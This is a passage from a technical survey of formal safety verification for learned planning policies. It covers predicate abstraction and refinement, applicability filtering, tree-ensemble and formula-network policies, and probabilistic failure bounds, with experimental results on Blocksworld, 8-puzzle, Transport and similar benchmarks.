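None of them proved any policy safe. The results were more mixed for the six unsafe policies, but IC3 and explicit predicate abstraction did not finish on any policy, safe or unsafe. The table gives the running times in seconds.

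| Unsafe policy | Steps to the accident | Witness splitting | Concretization exclusion | Fastest nuXmv algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring, 16 neurons per layer | 2 | 281 | 222 | 17 |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware, 16 neurons per layer | 2 | 169 | 10 | 8 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware, 16 neurons per layer | 4 | 8,039 | 7,383 | 811 |
| Transport, 16 neurons per layer | 1 | 1.3 | 335 | 246 |
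| Transport, 32 neurons per layer | 1 | 64 | 361 | 1,500 |
| Transport, 64 neurons per layer | 1 | 1.4 | 609 | 16 |

The fastest nuXmv algorithm, which was always a form of bounded model checking, was 10 to 22 times as fast as witness splitting on the first three policies and 11 to 189 times slower on the other three. All the accidents take at most four steps, so the comparison doesn't show which tool is better at finding long unsafe paths.

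Translating a policy for a general model checker was a reasonable way to verify it with existing software, and the experiment shows that this worked badly. The experiment is weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves, because nuXmv has no direct support for neural networks, whereas PPA had Marabou. This probably explains a large part of the difference, since PPA itself had finished in only a few cases when it used Z3 alone. A better test of the algorithms would give IC3 or bounded model checking a network-tailored solver too, but neither the 2022 nor the 2023 experiments include such a test.

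In 2022, Vinzent and Hoffmann compared the loop with their own bounded model checker, extended with k-induction. The checker proved no policy safe and missed one of the six accidents. Bounded model checking in nuXmv also missed that accident, but it found four of the other five between 4 and 14 times faster, so their own implementation had made unrolling look slower than it is.

PPA will probably still do better at proving safety, because unrolling needs a copy of the network for every step, even with a faster solver. In a similar comparison for the 2026 probabilistic extension of PPA, Vinzent and colleagues tried five probabilistic model checkers. Only one of them solved any instances, and it solved just one.

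### Choosing predicates by what the policy responds to

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable whose value differs between the two states, even if the policy's decision doesn't depend on that variable. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to select only the relevant variables. They adapted VeriX, which explains a network's decision by finding a set of inputs that, if held fixed, guarantee the decision when the other inputs change within a given range.

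Suppose the loop has to separate (1, 0), where the cart's policy picks back, from a witness (2, 1), where it picks forward. Ordinary witness splitting adds x < 2 and y < 1. The adapted method starts from the witness and tests which variables can move towards their values in the other state without changing the policy's decision. Changing y alone gives (2, 0), where the policy still picks forward, so y is irrelevant. Changing x as well gives (1, 0), where the policy picks back, so x is relevant and the method adds only x < 2.

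The result depends on the order of the tests. If the method had tested x first, it would have reached (1, 1), where the policy also picks forward, and would have kept y instead. The method therefore starts with the variables that seem to affect the network's outputs least. For each variable, it compares the outputs at the variable's lowest and highest values, keeping the other variables at their witness values. In the example, the outputs change by a total of 4 for x and 1 for y, so it tests y first.

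The method limits the variables' movement to a fraction ε of the distance between the two states. It uses binary search to find the smallest ε at which at least one variable becomes relevant. Marabou runs each test, and the extra queries take little time compared with the rest of the verification.

The study also varied the constant in each new predicate. Besides splitting at the witness, it tested splits halfway between the two states and at the distance given by ε. The experiment compared seven configurations on 18 policies, with ten runs of each. One configuration chose both the variables and the constants at random.

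No configuration was clearly the best. Of the 16 policies that at least one configuration decided, the new method of selecting variables was fastest on 7, using all variables on 5, using only the variable with the largest effect on the outputs on 3, and random choice on 1. On 9 policies, all the configurations, including the random one, had average times of the same order of magnitude. Splitting at the witness tended to work better than the other two options.

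The new method added fewer predicates for policy-induced spuriousness, but the loop took more rounds and added more predicates for other reasons. For one policy with six blocks, the number of predicates added because of the policy fell from 20 to 11, while the number of rounds rose from 20 to 32. The final sets contained 38 and 39 predicates. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small for a careful choice of variables to help, and the good results of the random choice support this.

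The loop's running time also varied by chance between repeated runs, because the solver may return any of several witnesses and the search may encounter equally promising abstract states in a different order. For every configuration, the standard deviation of the running time was of the same order of magnitude as the average on at least half of the 16 policies. The main 2023 experiment had proved one four-block policy safe in seven hours, but the average time with ordinary witness splitting implies that at least six of the ten repeated runs reached the 12-hour limit. At least one repeated run also decided an eight-block policy that the main experiment had left undecided. The result of 20 decided policies out of 27 could therefore change somewhat if the experiment were repeated.

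### Refinement methods since 2023

Later work has changed little about how the loop chooses predicates after the policy makes an unexpected decision. The 2026 extension handles individual spurious paths as before. A probabilistic counterexample may consist of several paths that must all begin in the same state, so the extension adds a refinement method, *start witness splitting*, that separates start states. A publication list at Saarland University, where Vinzent works, includes this paper but no later one on predicate selection.

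Several ideas from the 2022 workshop paper could still reduce the number of predicates. One is *lazy abstraction*, which adds a predicate only in the part of the abstraction where the spurious path occurs. At present, each new predicate can split abstract states everywhere, even where it is not needed. Vinzent and Hoffmann also proposed predicates that combine several variables, which would suit diagonal decision boundaries such as x + y ≥ 100.

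Another approach, *Trainify* by Jin, Tian and colleagues, trains a network on abstract states and refines those states when verification fails, so that training and verification use the same abstraction. This avoids having to find suitable predicates for a finished network, but it cannot verify a policy already trained by other means.

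## Which kinds of learned policy can be verified?

At least one of the policies that the refinement loop proved safe avoids accidents only by *stalling*, which means picking an action it cannot execute. *Applicability filtering* prevents this by letting the policy choose only among actions it can execute in the current state. This makes a safety proof more informative, but it also makes each query harder. The added difficulty depends partly on the kind of policy, which need not be a ReLU network.

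### When a policy stalls

Suppose the guard of back is x = 2 instead of x ≤ 2, so the cart can move back only from position 2. The network and the start states (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) stay the same.

In (1, 0), the network outputs 1 for back and 0 for forward. Without a filter, the policy picks back, which has no applicable operator, and the execution ends. Executions from (2, 0) and (3, 0) also cannot get past (1, 0), so the policy is safe. With the filter, forward is the only choice in (1, 0), so the cart can move to (0, 0), and the same network is unsafe from all three start states.

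The filter removes only avoidable stalls. In (0, 0) neither label is applicable, so even a filtered policy has to stop there.

Filtering also helps with training. Without it, a network has to learn which actions are possible in each state, which the planning model already specifies. A proof for a filtered policy holds only if the running system applies the same filter.

### What the filter adds to a query

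Let π_l be the network's output for label l. Without a filter, the policy can pick l in a state if

π_l ≥ π_l′ for every other label l′.

With the filter, the condition becomes

π_l ≥ π_l′ **or** no operator with label l′ is applicable, for every other label l′.

The rest of the query already requires l itself to be applicable. For the modified cart, back is inapplicable if x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3, so the condition for forward is "f ≥ b or x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3". The state (1, 0) satisfies it because x ≤ 1, even though b > f.

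Most tasks have more operators per label. Suppose n operators share the label l′, and each guard consists of m constraints that must all hold. Then l′ is inapplicable if every guard contains at least one false constraint. Marabou accepts a disjunction only as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear constraints. A naive translation therefore lists every way to pick one false constraint from each guard, which gives mⁿ alternatives. Ten operators with four constraints each produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 alternatives for a single rival label.

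Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid this by writing one disjunction per operator. For an operator with guard constraints g₁, …, g_m, it is

π_l ≥ π_l′ or ¬g₁ or … or ¬g_m.

If l has the larger output, all n disjunctions hold. Otherwise, every guard must contain a false constraint, as the filter requires. The example now needs ten disjunctions with five alternatives each, or 50 alternatives in total. In the worst case, the solver may still have to try many combinations, but it can rule out an alternative once instead of in many separate copies.

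*Entailment checks* simplify the disjunctions further, using facts that follow from the rest of the query. One check drops an operator's whole disjunction if the operator's guard cannot hold anywhere in the current abstract state, because the disjunction is then always true. For the cart, back is never applicable in an abstract state where x = 1, so the algorithm removes the comparison of the two outputs from the query.

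The other check tests single constraints by using the bounds on the variables to compute the smallest and largest values that the constraint's linear expression can take. If every value in this range satisfies the constraint, it is always true, and if none does, it is always false. In an abstract state where x = 2, both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3 are false, which leaves only f ≥ b, the same condition as without the filter.

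### Stopping at the goal

Vinzent and Hoffmann also changed the safety property. Their earlier work counted a policy as unsafe even if it reached an unsafe state only after completing its task. Under a *reach-avoid* property, an execution ends when it reaches a goal state, so only unsafe states reached before then count. They encode this by adding the condition "not a goal state" to every guard and to the unsafety condition.

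For example, if the goal of the modified cart is x = 2, the filtered policy is safe from (2, 0) and (3, 0), because the cart stops before it reaches (1, 0). The policy is still unsafe from (1, 0).

Despite its name, the property does not require the policy to reach the goal. Its definition also varies slightly between papers: Vinzent and Hoffmann ignore states that are both goal states and unsafe, whereas later papers on tree ensembles count reaching such a state as a safety violation. The two definitions are equivalent if no state is both a goal and unsafe.

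### What filtering costs, and what it reveals

Vinzent and Hoffmann tested the 27 networks from 2023 under the same time and memory limits. The table shows how many policies each version decided. Both versions with the filter also use reach-avoid properties.

| Task | No filter | Filter, naive encoding | Filter, all improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 safe | 4 safe | 5 safe |
| 6 blocks | 5 safe | none | 3 safe |
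| 8 blocks | 1 safe, 1 unsafe | none | 1 unsafe |
| 8-puzzle | 1 safe, 2 unsafe | none | 6 unsafe |
| Transport | 3 unsafe | 3 unsafe | 3 unsafe |
| Total | 19 | 7 | 18 |

The separate disjunctions made the largest difference, raising the number of decided policies from 7 to 17 on their own. For one four-block policy, all the improvements together cut the time from 11.5 hours to 40 seconds.

Vinzent and Hoffmann conclude that verification with the filter now comes close to verification without it. This is true of the totals but not of every task. Verifying one six-block policy took 98 seconds without the filter and 6.3 hours with it.

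The filter changes the verdict from safe to unsafe for one 8-puzzle policy, the cost-ignoring one with 32 neurons per layer, which took 4.4 hours to prove safe without the filter. With the filter, all six 8-puzzle policies have a real path to an unsafe state. Stalling also makes a policy's probability of failure look lower than it would be with a filter.

Switching to reach-avoid changed no verdict, but this is weak evidence that the distinction rarely matters. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues report in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* that the 8-puzzle and Transport networks never reach the goal. Stopping at the goal could therefore hardly change the verdicts for those networks.

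### Policies made of decision trees

The tree-based policies to which Jain and colleagues applied PPA are *tree ensembles*.

A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is x < 2?" and ends in a leaf that holds a score for each label. An ensemble adds up the scores from all its trees, and the label with the highest total wins. A random forest trains its trees independently, whereas gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Two small trees can reproduce the cart's policy exactly:

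| Tree | Question | Forward score | Back score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x < 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 ≤ x < 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x ≥ 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | y < 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | y ≥ 1 | 2 | 0 |

In (1, 1), forward gets 0 + 2 = 2 and back gets 1 + 0 = 1, so forward wins, as it does in the network.

Verification researchers have been interested in decision trees for some time. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) presented a way to learn single decision trees that are easy to verify. It verified a policy for a toy version of Pong using a set of states that the policy never leaves.

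Veritas, the solver that answers PPA's queries here, searches for the state where the desired label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label by the most. It starts with a box, which is a range of values for each variable, and shrinks it until it overlaps only one leaf of each tree. All states in the box then get the same scores.

Comparing the label with all its rivals at once is important because forward can beat left in one state and right in another without beating both in any state. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) reports that earlier algorithms could analyze only two classes at a time, and that naively reducing larger problems to two-class ones can give wrong results.

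Veritas accepts only boxes as constraints, but a planning query also contains guards and updates that link several variables. Jain and colleagues turn these into extra trees that penalize the desired label. For the update x′ = x − 1, they would treat x′ as an additional input. Only three of the 16 combinations of x and x′ satisfy the equation, so the encoding adds 13 trees, one for each combination that doesn't. Each tree lowers the label's score for its combination by 4, the largest possible difference between two total scores here, so the label cannot win in a state that violates the update.

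The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint. Jain and colleagues consider this acceptable because most constraints in PPA involve few variables. For real-valued variables, which have infinitely many values, they use the thresholds that appear in the trees to divide the values into finitely many ranges.

The same technique implements the filter, using an extra set of trees that penalizes each label in the states where that label is inapplicable. With the modified guard, the score of back in (1, 0) drops from 1 to −3, so the policy selects forward, which scores 0.

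### How trees compare with networks

Jain and colleagues trained each ensemble to imitate a neural network. For the tasks with integer variables, they ran the network from 5,000 start states and recorded its output for every action. They then fitted ensembles of 5 to 30 trees with a maximum depth between 4 and 15, and selected the one with the highest average reward over 10,000 test runs. They discarded any policy that had an accident in these runs.

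Except on Beluga, the ensembles chose the same action as the network nearly all the time and reached the goal as often. Beluga is a logistics task based on an application at Airbus. Parts arrive by plane in the wrong order, and the policy must store them without filling every rack.

Verifying the ensembles was faster than verifying the networks, often by orders of magnitude, with one exception in Transport. In several cases PPA proved an ensemble safe within seconds but could not decide the original network in 12 hours. The specialized solver, Veritas, contributed a lot to this speedup. Gurobi was about as fast as Veritas only on the smallest Blocksworld tasks, and everywhere else Veritas was at least ten times faster than both Gurobi and Z3.

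The general model checker nuXmv, which proved none of the neural policies safe, did much better on trees. With the filter on, some of its algorithms beat PPA on Beluga and on a version of Transport with an extra input. This supports the suspicion that nuXmv's poor results on networks came more from the ReLU neurons than from its algorithms.

Jain and colleagues suggest that, on problems small enough to verify, trees often offer a better trade-off between quality and ease of verification than neural networks. Their evidence is selective, because they dropped the 8-puzzle after neither a network nor a tree ensemble learned to solve it, and they could choose each ensemble from dozens of candidates.

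Their other new task is the Turtlebot. They used two networks that Amir and colleagues had trained and asked whether the robot can ever hit an obstacle initially K steps away. Unrolling would need more copies of the policy as K grows. The time PPA took for the safe network hardly changed with K, because the proof depended on the same small set of facts at every distance. The time for the unsafe network increased with K.

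The ensembles trained to imitate the unsafe network were safe, because they turn away at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence. The result also shows that proving an ensemble safe does not prove that the network it imitates is safe.

The Turtlebot's sensor readings are real numbers, so the argument that refinement always finishes does not apply. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that safety under a decision-tree policy is undecidable even for systems with the simplest dynamics, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. They also show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps, so it is believed to be harder than any problem in NP. Planning tasks with bounded integers have finitely many states, so the undecidability result does not apply to them.

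### Searching without abstraction

Trees also make it practical to use an older technique, computing the exact set of reachable states. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) stores this set as a *binary decision diagram* instead of listing the states. The diagram is a graph that tests one bit of the state at a time and merges identical parts. It can be small even if the set it describes is enormous.

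For each label, the method computes a diagram of the states where the policy picks that label. It then repeatedly applies the matching operators to all newly reached states at once, until it finds an unsafe state or reaches no new states. It needs no predicates and produces no false alarms.

The hard part is finding the states for each label without trying every combination of leaves. One shortcut stops as soon as a label has a lead that the remaining trees cannot overcome. In the cart's ensemble, the first tree gives forward a lead of 2 whenever x ≥ 2, and the second tree never favours back, so the method can skip the second tree for those states. Computing the policy's choices only for the states reached in the current step was the most effective improvement.

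This version decided 27 of the 30 tree ensembles, and PPA decided 26 of those 27. The difference in speed was larger, with this version taking 12 seconds and PPA 35 minutes on a six-block policy with 10 trees. Slower versions of the method, which compute the policy's choices for all states in advance, decided two more policies. For the remaining policy, which had eight blocks and 20 trees, the search established only that no unsafe path has 28 steps or fewer.

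Together, the two methods proved 28 policies safe and one unsafe. But both ran without applicability filtering, so some of the 28 may be safe only because they stall. The approach relies on trees testing one variable at a time, and it is unclear whether it would work for ReLU neurons, which combine many variables.

### Repairing a policy

Trees are also easier to repair than networks. Each state activates only one leaf in each tree, so changing a leaf's score affects only the states that activate it, whereas changing one weight in a network may affect decisions in almost any state. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues therefore correct bad decisions by changing leaf scores as little as possible. If no change to the scores works, they add trees.

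In the modified cart, no policy with the filter can be safe from (1, 0), because forward is the only applicable action there. The avoidable mistake is picking forward in (2, 0), where back is also applicable. Raising the back score from 0 to 3 in the leaf for x ≥ 2 corrects this mistake. The same leaf covers (3, 0), but back is inapplicable there, so the filtered policy still selects forward. The cart then moves between positions 2 and 3 and never reaches 1.

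After each round of repairs, the loop searches for more mistakes, and it can run a verifier as a last step. Cascioli and colleagues report that their loop made policies safer on nearly all benchmarks without reducing how often they reach the goal. The verifiers often ran out of time, but they proved some of the repaired policies safe.

### Networks made of logical formulas

A third class keeps the layers of a neural network but replaces the ReLU neurons with logical formulas. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses networks whose hidden neurons each compute an "and" or an "or" of true-or-false inputs. A final layer scores each label by adding up weights for the formulas that are true.

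The cart's policy needs only two formulas, "x ≥ 2" and "x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1". If each formula adds 1 to forward's score when it is true, and back always scores 0.5, the policy chooses forward exactly when at least one formula is true. These decisions are the same as the original network's.

Putrich and colleagues trained formula networks to imitate ReLU networks on 26 tasks, most with more than 10⁸ states and some with more than 10⁴⁴. All the formula networks use applicability filtering. One group learned only which action the original network picks, and the other learned its scores for all actions. Within 24 hours, PPA decided the safety of 5 of the original networks, 12 of the formula networks that learned only the chosen action, and 16 of those that learned the scores. The solver was plain Z3, which had been far too slow for ReLU networks.

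Most of these verdicts were "unsafe". PPA proved four policies in the second group safe, no more than it did among the original networks, but the proofs were much faster. One took 43 seconds instead of 6.3 hours. However, policies in the second group performed worse than the originals on several tasks, in the worst case reaching the goal 70 percentage points less often.

The comparison favours the formula networks because Putrich and colleagues had up to twelve versions of each and reported a safe version if there was one, but had only one original network per task. Many of the originals were also unsafe. Of the 21 that PPA could not decide, 18 had accidents in ordinary test runs.

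The choice of inputs also mattered. Using constraints already in the model, such as y ≤ 5, instead of one input for every possible value made the formulas about five times smaller and reduced timeouts.

### Policies for problems of any size

All the policies described so far have a fixed set of inputs, so a network trained on six blocks cannot take a state with seven as input. Much planning research therefore uses *graph neural networks*, which represent each object as a node and each relation between objects as an edge. The network keeps a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it using messages from neighbouring nodes. Since all nodes share the same weights, one network can handle any number of objects.

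One question about such a policy is whether it is safe for *every* number of objects. No algorithm can answer this in general, even if the policy has only one action to choose from. Suppose the objects are the cells of a Turing machine's tape, the single action carries out one step of the machine, and a state is unsafe if the machine has halted. If the machine halts, it uses only finitely many cells, so the policy reaches an unsafe state in every task with enough objects. The policy is therefore safe for every number of objects exactly if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all machines. Particular domains and policies may still allow a proof, for example by induction on the number of objects.

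The other question, whether the policy is safe for one given number of objects, is decidable because the task then has finitely many states. If the network uses sums and ReLU neurons, one could in principle write it out as an ordinary network and use the same methods as before. But with 20 objects, 32 numbers per object and ten rounds of messages, that network already has 6,400 neurons, compared with 128 in the largest policies that Vinzent and Hoffmann tested.

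Verifiers for graph networks exist. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) describes an exact one. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) introduces GNNV, which computes an over-approximation of the possible outputs when the numbers attached to nodes and edges vary. GNNV performed well on models of power systems and verified more graphs than CORA, one of the general tools in the yearly competition.

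GNNV does not yet handle changes to the graph's structure, which its developers list as future work. In a power grid, the lines may stay the same while the loads vary, but in Blocksworld, moving a block changes which blocks are connected, so a set of states usually contains many different graphs. A verifier for planning would have to account for all of them at once, as well as the effects of the actions.

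There seems to be no published safety proof for a graph-network policy in this kind of planning. The policy verification session at ICAPS's *Workshop on Reliability In Planning and Learning (RIPL; joint with HSRL)* (2026) included the work on symbolic search and formula networks but listed no talk on verifying graph networks.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are another option for policies of any size. In an ICAPS 2026 keynote abstract, Gerevini and Serina describe PlanGPT models that generate whole plans, which a separate program then checks. The check can guarantee that a particular plan is correct, but it has to be repeated for every new problem and proves nothing about the model that produced the plan.

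It may be more practical to train a tree ensemble to imitate a graph network on one task size and then verify the ensemble. The training method of Jain and colleagues does not require the imitated policy to be an ordinary network. The user would have to run the ensemble, since the proof would not cover the graph network.

### The largest policies so far

Blocksworld allows the most direct comparison between policy classes. The table lists some of the largest policies proved safe in the experiments on filtering, tree ensembles and formula networks.

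| Class | Policy | Task | Filter | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 6 blocks | no | 10 minutes |
| ReLU network | 2 layers of 16 neurons | 8 blocks | no | 2.2 hours |
| ReLU network | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 4 blocks | yes | 4 minutes |
| ReLU network | 2 layers of 32 neurons | 6 blocks | yes | 2.1 hours |
| Tree ensemble | 30 trees, depth up to 15 | 8 blocks | no | 1.2 hours |
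| Formula network | 1 layer of 128 to 512 logical neurons | four of the 26 tasks | yes | 43 seconds in one case |
| Graph network | none | – | – | – |

The number of neurons or trees only partly determines whether a policy can be verified. With the filter, PPA finished in less than four minutes for a network with 64 neurons per layer on four blocks, but did not finish within 12 hours for one with 16 neurons per layer on eight blocks. Among the tree ensembles for eight blocks, one with 30 trees has a proof, while one with 20 trees is still undecided.

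## How can the probability of failure be bounded?

In the proofs described so far, a policy is unsafe if any possible outcome can lead to an accident, whether the chance of that outcome is one in two or one in a million. By this standard, every policy is unsafe on the slippery version of Racetrack. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in aviation. Earlier studies proved that aircraft with a neural collision-avoidance system never collide, but only under strong assumptions about how the aircraft can accelerate. Without those assumptions, some unlikely series of accelerations will probably end in a collision, and a yes-or-no analysis then classifies the system as unsafe.

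The likelihood of an accident is often more useful to know than whether one is possible. If the model includes probabilities, a verifier can prove a statement such as "the probability of failure is at most 0.19" with the same rigour as "the policy never fails". An estimate based on sampled runs, by contrast, has some chance of being wrong.

### Chance and an adversary

Vinzent and colleagues extended PPA to such models in 2026. A *probabilistic operator* has a label and a guard, as before, but instead of a single update it has a probability distribution over several updates. Consider a variant of the cart without failed moves, in which the forward operator has two possible updates:

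- with probability 0.9, x := x − 1;
- with probability 0.1, x := x − 1 and y := 1.

The network and the back operator stay the same.

Several operators may still share a label, and the model gives no probabilities for the choice between them. The analysis therefore leaves this choice to an *adversary*, a function that picks one of the applicable operators with the policy's label in each state. Suppose the cart had another forward operator that sets y to 1 with probability 0.3. An adversary that maximizes the probability of a crash would pick this operator in (2, 0). Using the average of the two operators' probabilities, 0.2, would be justified only if we knew that each operator is chosen half the time.

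Once we fix the policy and the adversary, the model becomes a *Markov chain*, a system in which every state has fixed probabilities for its successors. A safety property now consists of a start condition φ₀, an unsafety condition φᵤ and a probability bound pᵤ. The policy is safe if, for every start state and every adversary, the probability of ever reaching a state that satisfies φᵤ is at most pᵤ. With pᵤ = 0, this is the earlier worst-case definition, as long as every outcome in the model has a probability above zero.

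The largest failure probability that any adversary can achieve from a state s is

V(s) = max over operators o of Σ p(u) · V(s_u),

where o ranges over the applicable operators with label π(s), u over the updates of o, p(u) is the probability of u, and s_u is the state that u produces. Unsafe states have value 1, and safe states in which the policy is stuck have value 0. *Value iteration* computes V by setting all other values to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly. Unlike the rule of Schmalz and Jain, this one takes the maximum only over the adversary's choices and averages over chance.

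### Finite and unlimited time

Suppose the cart starts in (2, 0), where the policy picks forward. With probability 0.9 the cart reaches (1, 0), and the policy sends it back to (2, 0). With probability 0.1 it reaches (1, 1), where the flag is set and failure is certain, because the policy picks forward again and the cart runs off the track.

The probability that the flag is set within k forward moves is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 0.65 for k = 10 and 0.995 for k = 50. Since the cart makes one forward move every two steps, it fails within 20 steps with probability 0.65. The probability tends to 1 as the number of steps grows, so the policy satisfies a bound of 0.7 for 20 steps but violates every bound below 1 for unlimited time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls these two kinds of property bounded and unbounded reachability.

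The example also shows the risk of stopping value iteration early. After 20 rounds, the computed value of (2, 0) is 0.65, although the true value is 1. The computed value is only a lower bound on the failure probability, so it cannot prove safety.

In a system with finitely many states, the probability of ever failing is below 1 only if an execution has some chance of reaching a point after which it cannot fail, such as a goal state where it ends. For a policy that is meant to run forever with a small risk at every step, the expected number of steps until failure, which is 20 for the cart, may be more informative.

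### Abstract distributions

The probabilistic version of PPA uses the same abstract states, but a transition leads to an *abstract distribution*, which records the abstract state that each update leads to. The transition exists if a single state s in the source abstract state satisfies the guard, the policy picks the operator's label in s, and every update takes s to the abstract state recorded for it. The query still contains only one copy of the network, but it must describe all successors of s together. The continuous relaxations and the other shortcuts still apply.

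To see what this abstraction can lose, suppose again that the cart can move back only from position 2, so the policy stalls in (1, 0). The failure probability is 0 from (1, 0), 0.1 from (2, 0) and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 from (3, 0).

With the predicates x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, these three states form one abstract state. Because of (3, 0), it has a forward transition that leads back to the same abstract state with probability 0.9 and to the loaded states with probability 0.1. An adversary in the abstraction can use this transition repeatedly, as if the cart were always at position 3. The abstraction therefore gives a failure probability of 1. Adding the predicates x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2 separates the positions and gives the correct maximum of 0.19.

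The abstraction can overestimate the failure probability but never underestimate it, because an adversary in the abstraction can imitate any adversary in the real system. So if the maximum failure probability in the abstraction is at most pᵤ, the policy is safe. To find this maximum, value iteration would need the whole reachable abstraction. Vinzent and colleagues instead use FRET-LRTDP, a search algorithm that builds the abstraction step by step and stops once it has found the worst adversary and abstract start state.

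### Four ways for a counterexample to be spurious

If the abstract maximum is above pᵤ, the counterexample is an adversary and an abstract start state. It usually contains many unsafe paths, possibly infinitely many, but a finite number of them is always enough to exceed pᵤ. The algorithm collects these paths from most to least probable.

The number of paths can still be large. In the original variant, the cart fails after the first forward move with probability 0.1, after the second with probability 0.09, after the third with probability 0.081, and so on. It takes seven of these paths to exceed a bound of 0.5. If each forward move set the flag with probability 0.001 instead, it would take 693.

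The counterexample can be spurious for four reasons:

| | The system rules it out | The policy rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| One path | no start state allows this sequence of moves | the policy picks a different label along the way |
| A set of paths | no single start state allows enough of the paths | the policy does not follow enough of the paths from any single start state |

The existing refinement loop handles problems with single paths. Problems with sets of paths arise only with probabilities, because the probabilities of a counterexample's paths can be added only if the paths all start in the same state.

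For example, a truck will take either the north road (r = 1) or the south road (r = 2), depending on its start state. A storm blocks the north road with probability 0.3, the south road with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.4. The truck crashes if its road is blocked. An abstraction without a predicate on r maps both start states to the same abstract state. It contains two unsafe paths, one for each road, in which the truck takes that road and the storm blocks it. Together they have probability 0.6, which exceeds a bound of 0.5. Both paths can occur, but they begin in different start states, so the truck crashes with probability only 0.3 from either one.

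Vinzent and colleagues detect this with a *MaxSMT* solver, which looks for a solution that meets all the required constraints and satisfies weighted constraints with the largest total weight. Here a solution is a start state, and the weights are the probabilities of the paths possible from it. For the truck, the largest total is 0.3.

A total below pᵤ does not prove that the counterexample is spurious, because the algorithm may not have collected all of its paths. The algorithm therefore adds the probability of the uncollected paths to the total. If the truck's counterexample had an abstract probability of 0.9, the two collected paths would leave 0.3 uncollected. Adding this to the total of 0.3 gives 0.6, which exceeds the pᵤ of 0.5, so the algorithm would have to collect more paths. In the actual example, no probability is left uncollected, so the sum stays at 0.3 and the algorithm refines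 the abstraction. It also refines if it has collected more than pᵤ in abstract probability and the least likely path has a probability below 0.00001, because the collection might otherwise never end.

The new predicates come from *start witness splitting*. The algorithm takes one start state that allows the best set of paths, and one for each path outside that set. For each variable v, it then adds the predicate v ≤ c for every value c that v takes in these states, except the largest. For the truck, this gives the single predicate r ≤ 1. If a variable x took the values 1, 2 and 3, it would give x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2.

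### Checking what the policy does

The analysis of the counterexample has so far left out the network. If the system allows a high enough probability of failure from one start state, the algorithm checks whether the policy does too. An exact check would require a MaxSMT solver that can handle neural networks, and few exist. Vinzent and colleagues therefore use a simpler check, which asks whether there is a start state from which the policy follows *all* of the paths that MaxSMT selected. If there is, the policy is unsafe.

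The check can miss real counterexamples. Suppose paths A, B and C each have probability 0.3 and the bound is 0.5. The system can follow A and C from state s, and B and C from state t. MaxSMT may return A and C. If the policy does not follow both from a common start state, the check fails, even if it follows B and C from t with a total probability of 0.6. The algorithm then splits the abstract start state and continues. As in the worst-case version, the loop always finishes with a correct verdict.

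Users often don't know in advance which bound to ask for, so an incremental version of the algorithm computes an interval for the maximal failure probability. The upper end is the maximum in the latest abstraction, and the lower end is the largest probability of a set of paths that the policy has been shown to follow. The interval starts as [0, 1]. The algorithm tests a bound, raises it in steps of 0.05 when the policy is unsafe, lowers it when the policy is safe, and keeps all predicates between tests. It stops when the interval is no wider than 0.05. If it runs out of time first, the current interval is still correct.

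### Results on planning tasks

The experiments used 32 combinations of tasks and networks, with the usual time and memory limits. Vinzent and colleagues modified the tasks so that chance affects safety. Blocks may drop onto a table that can hold only a limited number of them, tiles may slip into unsafe positions, and an overloaded truck may drop a package. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Filter | Failure probability | Time |
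|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | no | 0.37–0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 64 | no | 0.17–0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 32 | no | 0.27–0.28 | 19 minutes |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 32 | yes | 0.17–0.44 | limit reached |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | no | 0.27–0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | yes | 0.95–1 | 57 minutes |
| Transport | 32 | yes | 0.10–1 | limit reached |

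The incremental version finished on 16 of the 32 instances. In ten of these, the lower bound was at least 0.95, so the policy fails from its worst start state with at least that probability. The other six had informative intervals, five of them on instances with four blocks. Of the 16 unfinished runs, five narrowed the interval to a width of less than 0.3, but ten, including all four for Transport, ended with an interval from 0.1 to 1.

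All 32 policies fail with a probability of at least 0.1 from some start state, and the lowest upper bound for any of them is 0.19. The experiments therefore show that the method can measure the risk of poor policies, but not whether it could prove a bound of, say, one in a million for a good one. A policy that rarely fails should have fewer real unsafe paths, which might make such a proof easier, but the abstraction would have to be precise enough to exclude nearly all the spurious ones.

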